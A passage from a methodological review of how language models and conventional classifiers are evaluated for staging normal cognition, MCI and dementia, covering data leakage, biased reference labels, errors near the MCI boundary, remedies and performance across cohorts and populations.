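The most common error in splitting data is to put visits from the same patient in both the training and test sets. If a woman's brain has barely changed between scans in March and September, and her diagnosis is the same, a model trained on the March scan can stage the September scan by matching it to the March scan. The 2025 brain-scan system by Chen and colleagues, built on FLAN-T5, used 8,315 scans from ADNI and counted each visit separately. Chen and colleagues state that they divided the data by patient, but Adiniaev and colleagues found the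 description ambiguous and rated the risk of bias as "some concerns".

Data from later visits can also leak into earlier ones. If a participant has no MMSE score from the first visit, a program may fill the gap with the score from the second, by which time the person may have declined. Otapo and colleagues fill gaps only from earlier visits. To test for leaks, they deleted all later visits for 60 randomly chosen people and checked that every calculated input stayed the same. They then repeated the check on the model's outputs for 40 people.

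Choosing a model by its performance on the test set is harder to notice. During training, researchers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints. Nie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that reads brain scans and picked the checkpoint that did best on their ADNI test set. Adiniaev and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias for this reason.

Picking the best checkpoint by its test score inflates accuracy more when the test set is small. Suppose 20 checkpoints would all be right 80% of the time in the long run. On 100 test patients, chance moves each score by about 4 points, and the best of the 20 would score about 87% if their errors were independent. Nie and colleagues had 2,244 test cases, which cuts the chance variation to about half a point. Picking the best of 20 would then add a point or so, or somewhat more if many cases were repeat visits. The choice of checkpoint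 therefore can't explain much of the 94% accuracy they report on ADNI, or most of the drop on outside cohorts.

A language model's training data may already include test cases when researchers split the dataset, so Wang and colleagues also used private records from Beijing. Zero-shot GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 38 points on ADNI but by only 8 to 11 points on the Beijing records. The larger gap on ADNI is consistent with leakage, but GPT-3.5 did worse there than giving the same answer for every case would have, so the gap may instead come from GPT-3.5 handling that task badly.

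ADNI's entry criteria appear in many papers, and a model trained on those papers has learned the cut-offs behind the labels. This helps it on ADNI even if it hasn't memorised any participant's records, but it doesn't help in a hospital that uses different criteria. Researchers could test for memorised records by giving a model half of a participant's scores and asking for the rest. Exact matches on several unusual values would be hard to explain without memorisation.

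### Marking that favours the model

The reference answers can be biased towards the model even if no test case leaks. For example, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers made the reference answers by correcting GPT-4's, and people tend to miss errors in an answer that looks plausible. Suppose GPT-4 is wrong about 100 of 500 notes and the reviewers overlook 20 of those errors. Those 20 answers are then counted as correct, so GPT-4's measured accuracy is 84% instead of 80%.

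A rival model that read those 20 notes correctly would lose 4 points, because its correct answers would count as wrong. Together, the two effects would widen the gap by 8 points, about half of GPT-4's 15-point lead over LLaMA-2 on the MMSE in Zhang and colleagues' study. They acknowledge a bias towards GPT-4, which they could have avoided by having the reviewers read the notes first.

Reporting accuracy only for confident answers has a similar effect. Suppose a model stages 200 patients:

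| Model's confidence | Patients | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Low | 80 | 44 | 55% |
| All | 200 | 158 | 79% |

A paper could report either 95% or 79% accuracy from these answers. The higher figure is fair only if the paper also states that the model left out 40% of patients, and if any method it is compared with could also leave out its doubtful cases. Nguyen and colleagues' best figure, also 95%, depends on a similar threshold for leaving out doubtful cases.

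### ChatGPT 3.5 and an AUC of 0.99

Almalki, Khadidos and Alhebaishi (2024), in *Enhancing Alzheimer's Detection*, report some of the highest figures for a general chatbot. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a prompt with ten labelled examples from ADNI and asked it to stage other records. Its accuracy was 97%, and its AUCs were 0.98 for both normal cognition and MCI and 0.99 for dementia.

The inputs Almalki and colleagues list include the CDR sum of boxes, the MMSE, the MoCA, the Functional Activities Questionnaire, the story recall score and the enrolment values of many of these, so the circularity objection applies in full. The inputs also include PET scan and spinal fluid measurements, although the paper presents the method as a cheap alternative to imaging.

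They don't say how many records ChatGPT staged, how they chose them, or whether the ten examples came from people who were also in the test. ADNI has several records per person, so such an overlap is possible and could inflate the accuracy. They refer readers to a figure for the confusion matrix, which would show which stages ChatGPT mistook for each other, but that figure shows the importance of different inputs.

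The AUCs add little information beyond the accuracy. An AUC normally requires a probability for each record, but ChatGPT returned a label, and the paper describes no way of getting a probability from it. An AUC calculated from labels alone is the average of the recall for a stage and the share of other people whom the model correctly leaves out of that stage. If ChatGPT correctly labelled about 97% of the people in each stage, these would be about 97% and 98.5%, which average to about 0.98. The labels alone would therefore produce the reported AUCs.

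The rest of the paper suggests a mistake in preparing the records. Almalki and colleagues also trained several conventional classifiers, which were right only 39% to 48% of the time. The inputs to one of them, a random forest, included two versions of a long cognitive test and a relative's ratings of the person's memory. Xu and Costen's classifiers had a balanced accuracy of about 85% with just three clinical scores.

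Two of the stage labels also appear to be swapped. One classifier labelled every record "dementia" and was right 45% of the time, so 45% of the test records must have had that label. Yet the paper describes MCI as the most common stage in the dataset. If the software numbered the stages alphabetically, as "CN", "Dementia" and "MCI", the researchers may have mistaken the third stage, MCI, for dementia.

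A later result supports this explanation. When Almalki and colleagues added each person's diagnosis at enrolment, a random forest's accuracy rose to 83%. It found only 51% of the records labelled MCI, but every record it classified as MCI had that label. This pattern would be strange for MCI but is expected for dementia, because people who had dementia at enrolment almost always still have it later. Repeating the enrolment diagnosis therefore gives no false alarms, but it misses everyone who developed dementia during the study.

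It is unclear whether ChatGPT also received the enrolment diagnosis. If it did, it could have staged most records by copying that diagnosis, and used the current sum of boxes to identify people whose stage had changed. Without the diagnosis, 97% accuracy would be hard to believe, since GPT-5-mini, a much later model, reached only 77% on ADNI by itself.

Almalki and colleagues conclude that language models can support early and precise diagnosis. Their results show at most that ChatGPT 3.5 reproduced the labels of an unknown number of records from inputs that had helped determine those labels.

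### Checks for any such paper

A reader can find most of these problems without the data or the code.

1. Find out how the study's clinicians made the diagnosis, and cross out every input that they used. An earlier diagnosis counts as one of these inputs. Then look for the accuracy without them.
2. Compare the result with the accuracy of always naming the most common stage. If the inputs include the CDR, compare it with the one-line rule as well.
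3. Count people, not visits or scans, and look for a statement that all of a person's records are on the same side of the split.
4. See which patients the researchers used to choose the prompt, the checkpoint and any confidence threshold. The final test should be on other people. Otapo and colleagues reused their test groups to decide when to stop training, but they say so and call the results "internal-validation" estimates.
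5. Follow the patients from the first count to the last. Zhang and colleagues make this easy by accounting for every note between the 765 they drew and the 710 they analysed.
6. Check whether the people who set the reference had seen the model's answers.
7. Recalculate one figure. Overall accuracy should equal the average of the recalls, weighted by the number of patients in each stage. This takes a minute, and it is enough to expose the error in the paper by Kannenieks and colleagues.
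8. For a language model, look for the exact version, the date of the test and the full prompt. Give more weight to results on private records, which the model is less likely to have seen in training.

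## Which patients and which numbers the models get wrong

A model can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly on people with MCI. *Neuro-Duo-MIL* (2026), a study of staging from MRI and clinical data, lists an earlier system with 96.9% accuracy over three stages but only 70% recall for MCI. Both figures can be correct only if few of the test patients had MCI. If one in ten did, missing 30% of them would account for 3 percentage points of the system's 3.1% error rate. In a memory clinic where half the patients have MCI, the same recall would mean an accuracy of at most 85%.

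### Errors around mild cognitive impairment

Conventional classifiers that lack the main cognitive scores also often miss mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Those built by Mieling and colleagues and by Kannenieks and colleagues recognised about 80% of cognitively normal people and 83% of people with dementia, but only 50% and 57% of people with MCI.

Most errors are off by one stage. *PROCESS-2* (2026) tested DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on speech transcripts. *Automated MoCA scoring for Arabic speakers using hybrid AI* compared the stages 24 people received when software scored their MoCA tests with the stages they received from manual scoring. The table adds results from three other systems. Some of the counts are calculated from reported percentages.

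| System | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Costen's random forest, without clinical scores | People with MCI | 20% correct, nearly half called normal |
| DistilBERT in *PROCESS-2* | 10 with dementia | 6 correct, 3 called MCI, 1 called normal |
| Arabic MoCA software | 7 normal | 5 correct, 2 called MCI |
| *Neuro-Duo-MIL* | 62 with MCI | 59 correct, 3 called dementia |
| Mistral 7B in MEMOIR-VLM, diagnoses hidden | 50 normal | At most 1 correct |

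The direction of the errors seems to depend on the inputs. The blood proteins of a person with MCI can look much like those of a healthy person, so a classifier that relies on them often labels that person normal. Language models that read scores or notes seem more likely to overstate impairment. Mistral did, and GPT-4o tended to rate memory clinic patients as more impaired than their clinicians had. But these are only a few studies with very different inputs. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy for GPT-4, and Nguyen and colleagues report only an average recall, so their figures don't show whether it more often overstated or understated impairment.

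A model can harm patients by overstating impairment as well as by missing it, since a healthy person wrongly classified as impaired may have an unnecessary lumbar puncture.

The 95% recall for MCI in *Neuro-Duo-MIL* is exceptional, but it may reflect circularity if the clinical data included the CDR.

### Why the boundaries are hard to find

To recognise MCI, a model needs good information about both test performance and daily function.

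Test scores overlap a great deal between diagnostic groups. *A comparison of visual assessment and semi-quantification*, a brain-scan study of 245 people from a memory clinic, reports an average MMSE score of 28 (standard deviation 2.1) for normal cognition, 26 (2.4) for MCI and 20 (6.5) for dementia. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 27 would misclassify about a third of the normal group and a third of the MCI group.

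ADNI's entry criteria allow the same overlap. In the version that *Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease* describes, the upper MMSE limit for Alzheimer's dementia is 26, so a person who scores 25 could enter the study in any of the three groups.

The boundary also depends on how researchers adjust for schooling. *Criterion Validation of Tau PET Staging Schemes in Relation to Cognitive Outcomes* cites criticism of ADNI's diagnoses and reclassifies its normal and MCI participants using norms for age, schooling and sex. Under one of its rules, a person has MCI if they score more than one standard deviation below the norm on both tests of the same ability, such as memory or language. Someone can therefore move from normal to MCI, or back, without any change in their scores.

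Doctors find the boundary difficult too. In the study by Leng and colleagues, physicians reading patients' records diagnosed MCI in 62 people and placed another 90 between two stages. The main analysis left out those 90, which removed many of the patients who would be hardest for a model to stage.

Some apparent model errors may come from the labels. *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (2026) reports the effect of relabelling people by thresholds on cognitive tests. The best F1 for three-way staging from speech rose from 0.60 to 0.68, and for a memory task it rose from 0.54 to 0.66. Changing the language model or the transcription software made less difference. The original labels may have contained mistakes, but the new ones may also have been easier to predict because they depended more directly on the abilities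 the speech tasks measured.

### Dementia with a normal MMSE score

All 134 people with dementia in the Beijing data had an MMSE of at least 26, so a model that applied the usual cut-off of 24 would have classified them all as normal. One of them, a 56-year-old man with 14 years of schooling, recalled 6 words out of a possible 60 over five attempts at a word list and scored 0 out of 9 for copying patterns with blocks. GPT-4 and the doctor both correctly diagnosed dementia.

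A person with dementia can reach a normal MMSE score because of a long education, but also because the test's questions are too easy to reveal some kinds of impairment. The Beijing dementia group averaged fewer years of schooling than the normal group (12.0 compared with 13.9).

### When spinal fluid and cognition disagree

Biomarkers often indicate a different stage than the patient's behaviour does. In the same memory clinic study, 206 people had an amyloid scan, which detects the same plaques that lower amyloid-beta 42 in spinal fluid. Ten of the 60 cognitively normal people had amyloid, while 36 of the 108 with MCI and 6 of the 38 with dementia did not. Classifying everyone with amyloid as impaired and everyone else as normal would have been wrong for 52 people, or 25%.

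CSF results are also weak predictors of how a patient with MCI will perform on cognitive tests. *Brain Atrophy and Clinical Characterization of Adults With Mild Cognitive Impairment* compares three groups of patients: those with no abnormal CSF markers, those with abnormal amyloid only, and those with abnormal amyloid, tau and nerve-injury markers. Only four cognitive measures differed, and only between patients with no abnormal markers and those with all three. Each group seems to have had only 10 to 15 patients, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

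Suppose a retired engineer of 72 has 18 years of schooling, an MMSE of 27 and a MoCA of 24. Detailed tests put his memory and planning far below the norm for his age and education. His wife has taken over the household accounts and his tablets because he kept making mistakes. All his CSF markers are normal. A model could reach any of the three stages, depending on which evidence it relied on:

| Evidence | Answer it suggests | Problem |
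|---|---|---|
| MMSE of 27 | Normal | The test is too easy for him |
| MoCA of 24, with a cut-off of 26 | MCI | The score doesn't show whether he is independent |
| Normal CSF | Normal | It makes Alzheimer's disease unlikely, but he could have another disease |
| Two impaired abilities and lost independence | Dementia | None |

The correct stage is dementia, probably from a cause other than Alzheimer's disease. If his CSF were abnormal, the likely cause would change but the stage would not. Researchers could test a model by changing only the CSF values. If its answer changed from dementia to normal, the model would be using evidence about the cause of an impairment to judge its severity. The prompt needs to offer "dementia" as an answer, since "normal", "MCI" and "Alzheimer's disease" would all be wrong for this man.

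Chen and colleagues' consistency reward could train a model to stage the engineer incorrectly. Their example of a contradiction is reasoning that describes normal biomarkers but concludes "Dementia", which would be the right conclusion for him.

### How GPT-4 and a doctor read the same scores

Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4's and a doctor's assessments of a cognitively normal 70-year-old man with 16 years of schooling. GPT-4 rated him slightly below normal on word-pair learning (12 out of 27), story recall (11.5), similarities (20 out of 26) and calculation (11 out of 18), and diagnosed MCI. The doctor considered all his results normal.

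The doctor compared each score with that test's cut-off. GPT-4 may not have learned the cut-offs in training, and the prompt gave only the maximum scores. The maximum doesn't show what a healthy 70-year-old typically scores, and few people of any age would score 27 out of 27 on the word pairs. GPT-4 also flagged the patient as possibly somewhat depressed because he scored 6 out of 21 on a depression scale, although scores up to 7 usually count as normal.

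Even a model that knew every cut-off could make this mistake if it gave too much weight to a few low scores. About 16% of healthy people score more than one standard deviation below average on any given test. If ten tests were independent, 82% of healthy people would have at least one such score. Requiring two low scores in the same area reduces the problem. With three areas and two independent tests in each, only about 7% of healthy people would qualify as impaired. (Real test scores are correlated, which makes the first figure lower and the second higher.)

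The doctor used a similar safeguard for the 56-year-old, grouping the tests by ability, grading each result as normal, mildly abnormal or severely abnormal, and looking for at least two severe abnormalities before calling an ability impaired. GPT-4 went through the scores roughly in the order of the prompt and then formed an overall judgment. It gave the right stage and identified the same problems as the doctor with memory, planning, spatial ability and calculation. It also listed a possible language problem, which the doctor did not diagnose even though the patient made errors in repeating phrases.

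For the 70-year-old, the doctor also asked for an MMSE and a rating of daily activities, and made the diagnosis of normal cognition depend on the activities rating. GPT-4 diagnosed MCI without asking for either.

Wang and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 makes such mistakes.

### Scales, maximum scores and wording

On some tests, a low score is a good result. The 70-year-old's record lists object naming as 0 out of 10 and repetition as 0 out of 37. These numbers must count errors, because the doctor rated both as normal and rated the younger man's 5 out of 37 for repetition as severely abnormal. GPT-4 also classified the 70-year-old's language as normal, either because it interpreted the scale correctly or because the record described his speech as fluent. Wang and colleagues found that in other cases it could mistake a low score on such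 a test for a sign of impairment. Writing "0 errors in 37 phrases" would remove the ambiguity.

GPT-4 also accepted wrong maximum scores. If someone typed a MoCA result of 27 out of 30 as "27 out of 50", a good score would look poor. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of mistake severely affected GPT-4's judgement of the test, and that someone reading the answer might not notice the mistake. A program could easily catch it by checking every maximum against a list of the correct ones.

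Small changes to the prompt sometimes altered GPT-4's answers considerably, although Wang and colleagues give no figures for this. GPT-4 also did worse with tables than with a list of named scores, especially when the prompt included solved cases. GPT-4.1-mini's results suggest that newer models may be less sensitive to layout.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, a study of nerve diseases outside the brain, researchers ran GPT-4o twice on 100 cases, and the two sets of outputs agreed with a kappa of 0.78. A clinic could run a staging prompt several times to see which patients get different answers, but this would not reveal mistakes the model makes every time.

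### Plausible reasons and actual causes

Wang and colleagues found that the reasons GPT-4 gave sometimes conflicted with its conclusion. Even when they agree, the reasons may not be what produced the answer. In the accuracy tests, GPT-4 could answer only with a single letter, and the explanations came from a separate request. For the 56-year-old, GPT-4 named dementia before listing its reasons. Because a model generates text in order, the written reasons can't have led to that answer, although the same scores may have influenced both.

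TAP-GPT may also have produced its explanations too late to affect its labels. Kearney and colleagues asked it for a label, an explanation and a confidence score, and it may have generated them in that order. They warn against treating such explanations as evidence of what caused a prediction.

To find out what caused a model's diagnosis, researchers have to change the inputs. Suppose a model diagnoses MCI in a woman and gives her MoCA score of 22 as the reason. If they change only that score, to 28, and the model still answers MCI, its answer didn't depend on the MoCA.

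A model trained to give consistent reasons may still give reasons that did not cause its conclusion. It is also unclear whether such training improves accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning stage raised accuracy in separating normal cognition from MCI by 1.5 percentage points, but they tested this by removing the whole stage, not the consistency reward alone.

Checking for contradictions would catch few errors, judging by the study of nerve diseases, where only 3 of the 69 errors found in GPT-4o's answers were contradictions. In 19 others, GPT-4o misstated or misapplied real facts, in 16 it relied too heavily on laboratory results or the patient's history, and in 5 it made something up.

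### Which faults persist in newer models

In Leng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o often made the opposite mistake to GPT-4 by relying too heavily on the MMSE and MoCA ranges. A newer model may therefore have learned the cut-offs but still give them too much weight.

Models can also overlook results that are in the record. In the 2023 study by Shea and Ma, GPT-4 sometimes recommended a type of scan or blood test the patient had already had, and it had trouble relating scan findings to the history. In the study of nerve diseases, GPT-4o relied on laboratory results and history, which suggests that it still had difficulty combining different kinds of evidence.

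Missing values seem to cause less trouble, as TAP-GPT's results suggested. In *A multimodal evidence-driven framework for clinical decision support in cognitive impairment*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) hid increasing amounts of the input data from a neural network that staged patients. The network's performance fell, but having a language model review its uncertain answers reduced the drop, especially when most of the data were missing.

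Confidence scores only weakly predicted errors for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. But GPT-4o agreed more closely with the physicians' diagnoses when the physicians were sure, so its errors were concentrated among patients whom the physicians also found difficult.

A better model could avoid misreading a scale or forgetting a cut-off. But even a model that reads test scores perfectly can't reliably tell MCI from mild dementia if nobody has recorded how the patient copes at home. The best response is then to ask about this, as the doctor in Beijing did.

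### Remedies and their measured effects

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce these errors. The table gives the results with and without each remedy.

| Remedy | Model | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from the CDR instructions (Leng and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Weighted kappa | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Guidelines, solved cases and brain measurements (Hou and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Accuracy | 69.7% | 80.4% |
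| Guidelines, solved cases and brain measurements (Hou and colleagues) | GPT-5-mini | Accuracy | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Similar patients and medical texts (Hu and colleagues) | Neural network plus a language model | Accuracy | 70.6% | 75.3% |
| Reasoning in steps, CDR 0.5 or 1 (Zhang, Ding and colleagues) | Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | F1 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning in steps, CDR 0.5 or 2 (Zhang, Ding and colleagues) | Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | F1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
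| Keeping only confident answers, no examples, cognitive tests (Nguyen and colleagues) | GPT-4-turbo | Accuracy | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Keeping only confident answers, 300 examples, tests and MRI (Nguyen and colleagues) | GPT-4-turbo | Accuracy | 83.5% | 94.6% |

The CDR passages, the only remedy in the table that consists of guidelines alone, had almost no effect. Hou and colleagues did not test guidelines separately from the rest of their system.

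Hu and colleagues tested their language model's corrections on 706 people from ADNI and found about 33 more correct stages. The results varied by three to four percentage points, nearly as much as the gain itself. A simple vote succeeded in the MEMOIR-VLM experiments, which suggests that some of the improvement may come from looking up similar patients rather than from the language model's reasoning.

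A program can also apply the cut-offs before the scores go into the prompt. Suppose healthy 70-year-old men with 16 years of schooling average 12 on the calculation test, with a standard deviation of 2 (invented figures). The prompt could then describe a score of 11 as "half a standard deviation below average, within the normal range" instead of "11 out of 18". Chen and colleagues label biomarkers and brain volumes in a similar way, but they don't report how much the labels improve accuracy.

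Fixed cut-offs can also overdiagnose mild impairment. *Evaluation of a research diagnostic algorithm for DSM-5 neurocognitive disorders* compares an algorithm's diagnoses with those of experts for 368 older people. With a cut-off of one standard deviation below the norm, the algorithm diagnosed mild neurocognitive disorder, roughly equivalent to MCI, in 220 people. The experts confirmed 141 of these diagnoses (64%), and the kappa for agreement was 0.43. For major neurocognitive disorder, roughly equivalent to dementia, they confirmed 54 of 72 (75%), with a kappa of 0.72. Code can prevent a misread scale, but someone still has to judge whether a few low scores amount to an impairment.

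Asking a model to check its own work can make its answers worse, as happened with GPT-4.1-mini on brain scans. Leaving out uncertain answers raised GPT-4-turbo's accuracy whenever the model was given examples. Without examples, it raised accuracy only when the model had both cognitive tests and MRI.

Collecting better information may help more with MCI. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) describes a zero-shot test in which a language model staged German speakers from recordings of them reading a story aloud and describing a picture. The model detected MCI better when the researchers added recordings of the same people recalling the story and the picture from memory.

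## Whether results hold in other hospitals and populations

Most results so far come from ADNI, whose volunteers have about 16 years of schooling on average. Adiniaev and colleagues describe it as a mostly white and highly selected research cohort. A model may not be as accurate in a hospital with other kinds of patients.

### How patients and records differ

Hou and colleagues tested AD-CARE in six cohorts with very different patients. The table gives the share of cases at each stage, and the average age and schooling of the people with dementia.

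| Cohort | Normal | MCI | Dementia | Age, dementia group | Years of schooling, dementia group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 36% | 45% | 20% | 76 | 15.5 |
| NACC | 63% | 25% | 11% | 71 | 16.1 |
| OASIS | 86% | 0% | 14% | 75 | 14.8 |
| AIBL | 73% | 15% | 12% | 75 | – |
| Xuanwu Hospital | 18% | 24% | 58% | 64 | – |
| Sun Yat-sen hospital | 10% | 15% | 75% | 67 | 11.2 |

AD-CARE's results in ADNI and OASIS showed that the share of patients with MCI can by itself raise or lower accuracy. Differences in severity also affect accuracy, because more severe dementia is easier to recognise. The average CDR in the dementia group was 0.64 in OASIS and 1.24 at Xuanwu Hospital.

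Hospitals also define the stages differently. In *An integrated CSF-serum biomarker model for predicting clinical progression in Alzheimer’s disease*, researchers at a hospital in Shenzhen staged patients mainly by their MMSE scores. A model given the MMSE could match those labels almost perfectly but do worse in a clinic where doctors give more weight to daily function.

The same cognitive test can differ between languages. Translators of the MoCA have to choose new words for the memory task and, for languages without an alphabet, replace the trail of numbers and letters. A score of 24 may therefore be easier to reach in one version than in another, and a prompt that contains only "MoCA 24" omits which version was used.

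Records from ordinary clinics also have gaps. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* (Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) covers 196 reports from a memory clinic in Bonn. Amyloid status was missing from 46% of the reports in the first sample and 42% in the second, and the MMSE was missing from 16% and 5%, so the amount of missing data varied even within one clinic. The Shenzhen researchers excluded 12 of their 103 patients because of missing data, but a clinic can't exclude patients for that reason.

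### The same model in a memory clinic and in primary care

Suppose a model correctly identifies 85% of people with dementia (its sensitivity) and 90% of people without it (its specificity). A memory clinic uses the model on 2,000 people, 30% of whom have dementia, and a primary care practice uses it on 2,000 people, 5% of whom have dementia.

| | Memory clinic | Primary care |
|---|---|---|
| People with dementia | 600 | 100 |
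| Correctly flagged | 510 | 85 |
| Wrongly flagged | 140 | 190 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 78% | 31% |
| Share of negative results that are right | 93% | 99% |

About 78% of positive results are correct in the memory clinic, but more than two-thirds are false positives in primary care. The same model produces more false positives there because many more of the people tested are healthy.

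A hospital can correct a conventional classifier's probabilities for a difference in dementia rates. Suppose the classifier learned from patients of whom 30% had dementia, and it gives a new patient a 70% probability. The odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. In a practice where 5% have dementia, the starting odds are 0.053 instead of 0.429, so the patient's odds fall to 2.33 × 0.053 ÷ 0.429, or 0.29, which is a probability of about 22%. A language model's stated confidence is harder to correct because nobody knows what dementia rate it reflects. The prompt could give the local rate, but someone would have to check that the model uses it properly.

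This correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. People with dementia in primary care often have milder symptoms than those already referred to a specialist. If sensitivity dropped to 70%, only 27% of the positive results in primary care would be correct.

### Two brain-scan systems outside ADNI

Two studies in the July 2026 review by Adiniaev and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on outside cohorts. Both models used brain scans and some patient information, so their results are only indirect evidence about staging from test scores.

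Nie and colleagues trained their model on MRI, PET and clinical data from ADNI. Its accuracy fell on both outside cohorts:

| Task | ADNI | OASIS | NACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Normal or dementia | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The error rate rose from 6% on ADNI to 14% on NACC for three stages, and from 1% to 9% for the choice between normal and dementia. The model therefore made more mistakes even on patients who should be easy to classify, not just on those near the boundaries of MCI. Choosing the model version on the ADNI test set probably inflated the ADNI accuracy, but by too little to explain most of the drop on NACC.

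The other system, from *FLIQA-AD* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025), also predicted each person's MMSE score. On ADNI, its predictions explained 90% of the variance in scores (R² of 0.90), with a typical error of 1.25 points. On 373 scans from OASIS, they explained 25%, with a typical error of 3.60 points. Based on those figures, predicting the average OASIS score for everyone would have given a typical error of about 4.2 points, only slightly worse than the model's.

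A simple adjustment for the new cohort, such as adding two points to every prediction, would not have fixed this. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.56, so even the best linear adjustment could have explained only 31% (0.56²) of the variance in actual scores.

FLIQA-AD separated normal cognition from dementia with 81% accuracy on OASIS, where always answering "normal" would have scored 61%. It scored 97% on ADNI, but that task had three stages, so the two results are not directly comparable. The OASIS result is puzzling because Chen and colleagues list the CDR among the patient details they used to write the model's input text, and the CDR defines the diagnosis in this OASIS dataset. A model that had the CDR and used it correctly should have been right almost every time.

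The simpler networks in the same study did much worse. One that used only the scans scored 91% on ADNI but 25% on OASIS, where guessing at random between the two labels would score about 50%. It probably labeled many people in OASIS as "MCI", which is always wrong there because the dataset doesn't use that label.

Chen and colleagues attribute their model's decline partly to differences in image resolution. A model that reads typed test scores doesn't have this problem, but it depends on how each hospital gives and interprets the tests.

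Conventional models can also fail in a new cohort. *Individualized prediction of clinical progression to dementia using plasma biomarkers* tested models that use blood proteins to predict which people with MCI will develop dementia. It scored them with Harrell's C, the probability that a model ranks two people's risks in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. For dementia of any cause, one model scored 0.77 in the MEMENTO cohort but 0.56 in the AIBL cohort.

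It would have been hard to guess from the cohorts' characteristics that the model would do better in MEMENTO than in AIBL. In AIBL, 42% of people developed dementia and the median MMSE was 27, close to the original cohort's 39% and 27. In MEMENTO, only 17% developed dementia and the median was 28. AIBL's people were older, however, which may have mattered. A hospital therefore has to test a model on its own patients, even if they resemble those in the published study.

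### Results by race and age

Hou and colleagues compared AD-CARE with five language models used alone, in three racial groups (Asian, Black and White) and four age groups (under 65, 65–74, 75–84, and 85 or over). On average, accuracy, F1, sensitivity and specificity varied 21% to 68% less across racial groups with AD-CARE than with the models alone, and 28% to 51% less across age groups.

These are relative reductions, so a 50% cut could mean a gap shrank from 10 points to 5 or from 2 points to 1. The main text also doesn't give the number of people in each group, which determines how much of a gap could be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its measured accuracy would usually fall within about 5 points of that in a group of 200 and within about 1.6 points in a group of 2,000.

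The differences between racial groups may also partly reflect differences between hospitals. The two Chinese hospitals contributed 679 cases, all from one racial group, and most of those patients had dementia. If the analysis included them, the Asian group had a very different mix of stages from the others. Those hospitals also provide only weak evidence about people with normal cognition, since the Sun Yat-sen cohort had only 20 of them. If AD-CARE recognised 15 of the 20, its true recall could be from about 53% to 89%.

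Hou and colleagues conclude that AD-CARE is less likely to over-diagnose or under-diagnose any racial group. Their results support this only if the reference diagnoses are equally accurate in every group. Suppose doctors apply the same MMSE cut-off to two groups of 100 people, and 20 healthy people in the group with less schooling fall below it and are diagnosed with MCI. A model that applied the same cut-off would agree with every diagnosis, so its measured accuracy would be 100% in both groups even though it misdiagnosed those 20 people.

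UCLA Health's *Alzheimer's Diagnosis & Care* describes a model that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles trained on the records of more than 97,000 patients to try to account for missed diagnoses. The model used positive-unlabelled learning, which treats people without a diagnosis as unknown rather than healthy. If doctors miss the disease more often in some groups, an ordinary classifier would learn to miss it in those groups too. The model detected 77% to 81% of cases in White, African American, Latino and East Asian patients, while conventional supervised models detected 39% to 53%.

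The gap is smaller and the detection rate is higher, but these figures don't include false alarms, which could still differ between groups. The system looks for Alzheimer's disease rather than assigning one of the three stages, and UCLA Health doesn't describe it as a language model.

### Schooling, language and test scores

People with little schooling score lower on the MMSE even without disease, so a model has to allow for schooling to stage them correctly.

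ADNI data are poorly suited to testing whether results hold for people with little schooling. If years of schooling roughly followed a bell curve, about one in nine people with dementia at the Sun Yat-sen hospital would have had four years or less, compared with almost nobody in ADNI.

A model trained on data that includes schooling won't necessarily use it to correct the test scores. At the Sun Yat-sen hospital, people with dementia averaged 11.2 years of schooling and people with normal cognition averaged 15.4. A classifier trained there could learn to treat little schooling as a sign of dementia. It would then be more likely to diagnose dementia in a farmer who left school at age ten, when it should make allowance for the effect of limited schooling on his score. Schooling does carry some information about dementia risk, so a good model would have to balance both effects.

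Researchers could check whether a language model corrects for education by giving it the same record twice and changing only the years of schooling. An MMSE score of 22 with no loss of independence should be weaker evidence of impairment in someone with 4 years of schooling than in someone with 16. If the answer stayed the same, the model would not be correcting the score. If the answer moved towards dementia with less schooling, the model would be treating lack of schooling mainly as a risk factor. Hou and colleagues did not test the effects of education or language on AD-CARE. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, ChatGPT probably couldn't have corrected for schooling, since the listed inputs didn't include it.

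Race is harder to interpret than schooling. The study of Mexican Americans described earlier found lower CDR limits for the more severe stages than the mainly Texas-wide sample. But Hou and colleagues point out that income, education, language and other illnesses can all affect cognitive performance, access to tests and the diagnosis itself. Two people of the same race can differ in all of these, so a correction based on race alone would be wrong for many patients.

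Some evidence suggests that language models can work with patients outside the English-speaking world. *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer’s disease* lists a system called CLONE, in which Llama 3.3 identified MCI in patients at a Korean hospital with 89.2% accuracy, 6.15 percentage points higher than the best ordinary prompt with examples. Both figures are consistent with a test on 65 people, which would mean the gain was four patients.

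In Bonn, Miklitz and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that ran on the hospital's own computers, to read German reports. The model extracted the facts that determine whether a patient can have lecanemab, and a fixed program then applied the eligibility rules. The researchers refined the system on 97 reports and tested it on 99 others from different periods. Its accuracy was 96% on the first set and 94% on the second, while the accuracy of a program that searched for specific words and phrases fell from 90% to 80%. However, both sets of reports came from the same clinic and followed the same template.

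The Bonn system also handled missing results sensibly. If a report gave no reason to rule out treatment but lacked an essential result, the answer was "potentially eligible", which was correct for 43% of the test patients. A staging model could similarly answer "can't tell without a rating of daily function" instead of guessing between MCI and dementia.

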